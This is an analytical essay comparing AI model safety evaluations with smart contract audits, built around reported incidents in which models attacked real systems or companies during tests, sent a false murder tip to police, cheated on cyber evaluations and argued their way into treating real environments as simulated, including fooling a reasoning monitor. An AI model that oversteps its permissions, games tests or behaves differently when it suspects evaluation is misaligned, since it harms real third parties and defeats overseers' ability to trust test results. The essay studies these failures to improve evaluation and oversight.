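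Something like this happened at Anthropic without an adversary. The company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs. That is about 1 run in 23,500, so a random sample of 3,000 would have had only a 12% chance of including even one. Yet when Anthropic recreated the key features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The failure was rare because the situation was rare. (The 141,000 records come from several models, and many of those runs probably had no connection, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

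Running the old tests more times would have helped little. Anthropic says it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also lists the coverage of its scenarios as a limitation of its method.

### A model can recognise a test

A smart contract runs the same code whether a tester or a customer calls it. A dishonest developer could write a contract that behaves differently in a testing environment, but an auditor could find that condition in the code. An AI model can detect from details of the task that it is being tested, and behave differently, without anyone having written such a condition.

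Models are getting better at recognizing tests. In the AISI exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The later Anthropic models attacked far less often and suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are better behaved or only better at spotting tests.

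Anthropic has measured test awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's figures. Investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction those choices changed, or by how much, so readers can't adjust the test results for them.

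Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its *n* tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − *r*)*n* runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate becomes 3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*). With 3,000 clean runs and *r* at 43%, the bound rises modestly, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 570. With *r* at 95%, it rises to 1 in 50. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

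Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. An attack is weaker evidence of danger when the model believes the victims don't exist. The same goes for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulation, where they took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated.

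That excuse has limits, because Mythos 5 also gave it in the real incidents. It took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right for now, but it will probably overstate the danger from models that identify simulations correctly.

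Developers can't easily solve the problem by making tests more realistic. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October report (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). OpenAI has removed live internet access from frontier training. These are sensible precautions, but an isolated test has to imitate the internet, and the imitation gives a model more clues that it is being tested. In one AISI study, an agent in an isolated environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was. Contract testers don't have this problem because they can copy the whole state of a blockchain and attack the copy without touching anyone's money.

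### No exact definition of a failure

An auditor can state a contract's invariants exactly, and a program can check them. Certora chose the wrong properties for Balancer, but nobody disputed afterward what the missing property was. A model's failures are much harder to define, because acceptable behaviour depends on the context and on what the user meant.

In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the task. Anthropic calls the attack reckless because the model never checked whether it had permission. Some of the fault also lies with the people who wrote the exercise, because their instructions did not say which systems were in scope, a rule that a human penetration tester would have insisted on.

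Even a test with a precise goal can fail, because a model can meet the stated condition without doing what the designers wanted to measure. A program can check whether a model has retrieved a piece of protected data, for example, yet AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Similarly, Balancer's pools lost money while satisfying both of the properties Certora had proven.

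Results also depend on which questions evaluators ask. Järviniemi and colleagues put seven models back into the AISI incident just before the attack. Six of them often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. So an evaluator who relies on interviews may misjudge what a model will do, and the size of the error depends on the question.

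Two careful investigations of one model can also disagree. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 stopped during its incident once it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In AISI's scenario, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even after AISI added 16 clarifications. When AISI also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The scenarios differed in many ways, so both results could be right. Auditors who disagree about a line of Solidity can run it to find out who is right, but no such test can settle a disagreement about how a model behaves in general.

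The grader adds more uncertainty. In the AISI study, Opus 5 ran the simulated scenarios and classified the results, including its own. The researchers checked some of the records by hand, but a bias in that one model could have affected the whole comparison.

### Withdrawing a model

A developer can switch off a hosted model, add a filter or limit what it may connect to, and every customer gets the change at once. Few smart contracts allow anything comparable. Balancer, for example, could not pause its older pools during the theft. OpenAI can stop the output of a training or testing job within 35 seconds of an order to halt, while small groups of key holders typically needed 30 minutes to contain a theft.

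This makes a missed flaw in a hosted model less harmful than one in an unchangeable contract. The developer can release a model to a few customers, watch how it behaves and correct it. But switching quickly helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it can't undo what the model has already done. Customers who have built services on the model will also press the developer to keep it running.

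A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, gives up this control. Anyone with a copy can run the model for as long as they like, just as anyone can keep using a contract that has no upgrade mechanism. They can also alter their copy by training it further, whereas nobody can alter such a contract. AISI examined biology models with published weights whose developers had filtered out dangerous training data. It found that the filtering was effective, but that later training might undo it.

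The case for thorough tests before release is therefore as strong for open models as for contracts, but there is little time to do them. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If evaluators discover a dangerous ability in a hosted model, they may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar one.

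### Harm that nobody notices

Thefts from smart contracts are usually obvious, but a model's mistakes often leave no evidence that an outsider would recognise. Philadelphia's police flagged the false murder tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. They learned that an AI model had written it only when Anthropic told them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and informed the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay came before the company knew about the tip, so a rule requiring prompt reporting would have done little to shorten it. If the tip had got past the spam filter, investigators would have had no obvious way to tell it from one sent by a member of the public.

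The exchange Osmosis took about as long to notice the Nomic theft. Anyone could have found the theft by comparing two public numbers, but only Anthropic had the records that connected Claude to the tip.

A developer's search of its own records may also miss cases. Anthropic's first search missed a group of tests that had been connected to the internet, and so missed a January 2026 incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found that incident in August, while assembling records for an outside investigator. It then ran a much larger search of about 481 million records, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million picked out by an automatic filter. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

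That result is reassuring but weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the researchers presumably designed the search with those four in mind. Anthropic also tested an offline monitor that reads a model's reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

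According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI noticed its incident for an unrelated reason, when its security team detected unusual transfers of data out of the research systems on 28 July. The people who ran the evaluation were studying what the model could do, and evidence of misbehaviour can go unread in the records of such a test.

### Was it a miss?

Counting the misses of AI evaluations would first require a definition of a miss. A rough equivalent of a contract auditor's in-scope miss would be harmful behaviour that the evaluators did not report, in a version they tested and under conditions they reported covering.

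Anthropic's incidents show how hard this is to apply. The company admits that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The failure was a miss if the audits were supposed to cover the model's behaviour in general, but it was out of scope if they covered only the scenarios Anthropic had tried, none of which resembled the incident. Developers could avoid ever recording a miss by defining their tests narrowly enough.

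It could also count as an unfixed finding. Anthropic says its earlier reports described milder forms of the same behaviour, in which Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business and Mythos Preview searched a computer for users' credentials. Evaluators had seen the defect but underestimated its possible consequences, as Trail of Bits did with Balancer's rounding.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Anyone classifying the cases in July would have reached a different answer.

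### Reports and records that outsiders could match

Outsiders have tried to count what audits of contracts missed. To do the same for AI models, they would need reports that give the exact version tested, the access the evaluators had and what the evaluators left out. Some reports already give much of this. Järviniemi and colleagues state how many runs each model had, that they could read its full reasoning, and that they had switched off the cyber filters. They also disclose that Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% result may be too low. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work excluded harm that people cause intentionally and problems such as flattery.

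A version name in a report is useful only if incident records contain it too. A developer could calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from each model's weights, publish it, and cite it in every test report and incident report. The draft standard ERC-7512 would do roughly the same for contracts. Anyone could check the fingerprint of a model with public weights, but for a hosted model, an inspector would have to check it on the company's own computers.

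Incident records are currently the weaker half of the evidence on AI models. Anthropic has published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident for others to analyse, which is more than most victims of contract thefts do. But public records of contract thefts don't depend on anyone's consent, whereas Anthropic's October report withholds the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The report therefore gives less detail on each case.

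The developer of a hosted model knows how many tasks the model has performed, whereas most counts of contract hacks lack such a total. With honest incident records, the developer could calculate failures per million tasks for each version and compare that rate with the rate it had predicted from its tests.

### Estimates that don't need incidents

Evaluators could estimate how many problems they missed before anything goes wrong. Two teams could test the same version separately and use the overlap in their findings to make the estimate, as in the capture-recapture method. AISI and Anthropic both investigated Mythos 5 and concluded that its reasoning was biased toward finishing the task. Their agreement can't support such an estimate because they shared and discussed their findings during AISI's work. Cooperation probably improved both investigations, but for the overlap to be informative,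 each team would have to record its own findings before sharing them.

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it. AISI has used this kind of exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. The organisers can calculate a true recall rate because they know the answer. But as with every benchmark that uses planted answers, the flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find than the ones researchers think to plant.

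### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their consequences, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

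Neither law seems to have required a report of the AISI incident or the Philadelphia tip, because neither event caused harm of that kind. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but Mythos 5 was deceiving outsiders. Reports under these laws will therefore probably cover disasters and omit near misses, which are more common and would be better evidence of how well evaluations work.

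Both duties also depend on the developer noticing the incident. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would have met California's 15-day limit if the law had applied, because the 72 days before Anthropic found it would not have counted. Researchers may learn little from the reports, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries each year. To match incidents with evaluations, researchers would need at least the model version and the type of failure.

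California's law also requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

AI developers choose most of their outside evaluators, so those evaluators have the same weak incentives as contract auditors. AISI is an exception because the British government funds it, but AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. AISI has still published unwelcome results, including the attack rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

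Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate its four incidents. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. Outsiders normally get far less access. But Anthropic chose METR after the incidents became public, and the agreement runs for eight weeks unless both sides extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

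Some researchers want such access to become routine. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

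Labels of this kind would show how much scrutiny a model had received, which the word "audited" doesn't show for smart contracts. The upper levels would also deal with drift better than a single test before release. However, a label can't show how many flaws the auditors missed, and even after a demanding audit, a developer that receives a bad report can currently choose who writes the next one. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Developers might reasonably object to sharing their most valuable secrets with people they had not chosen, and few organisations have the skills to do the job.
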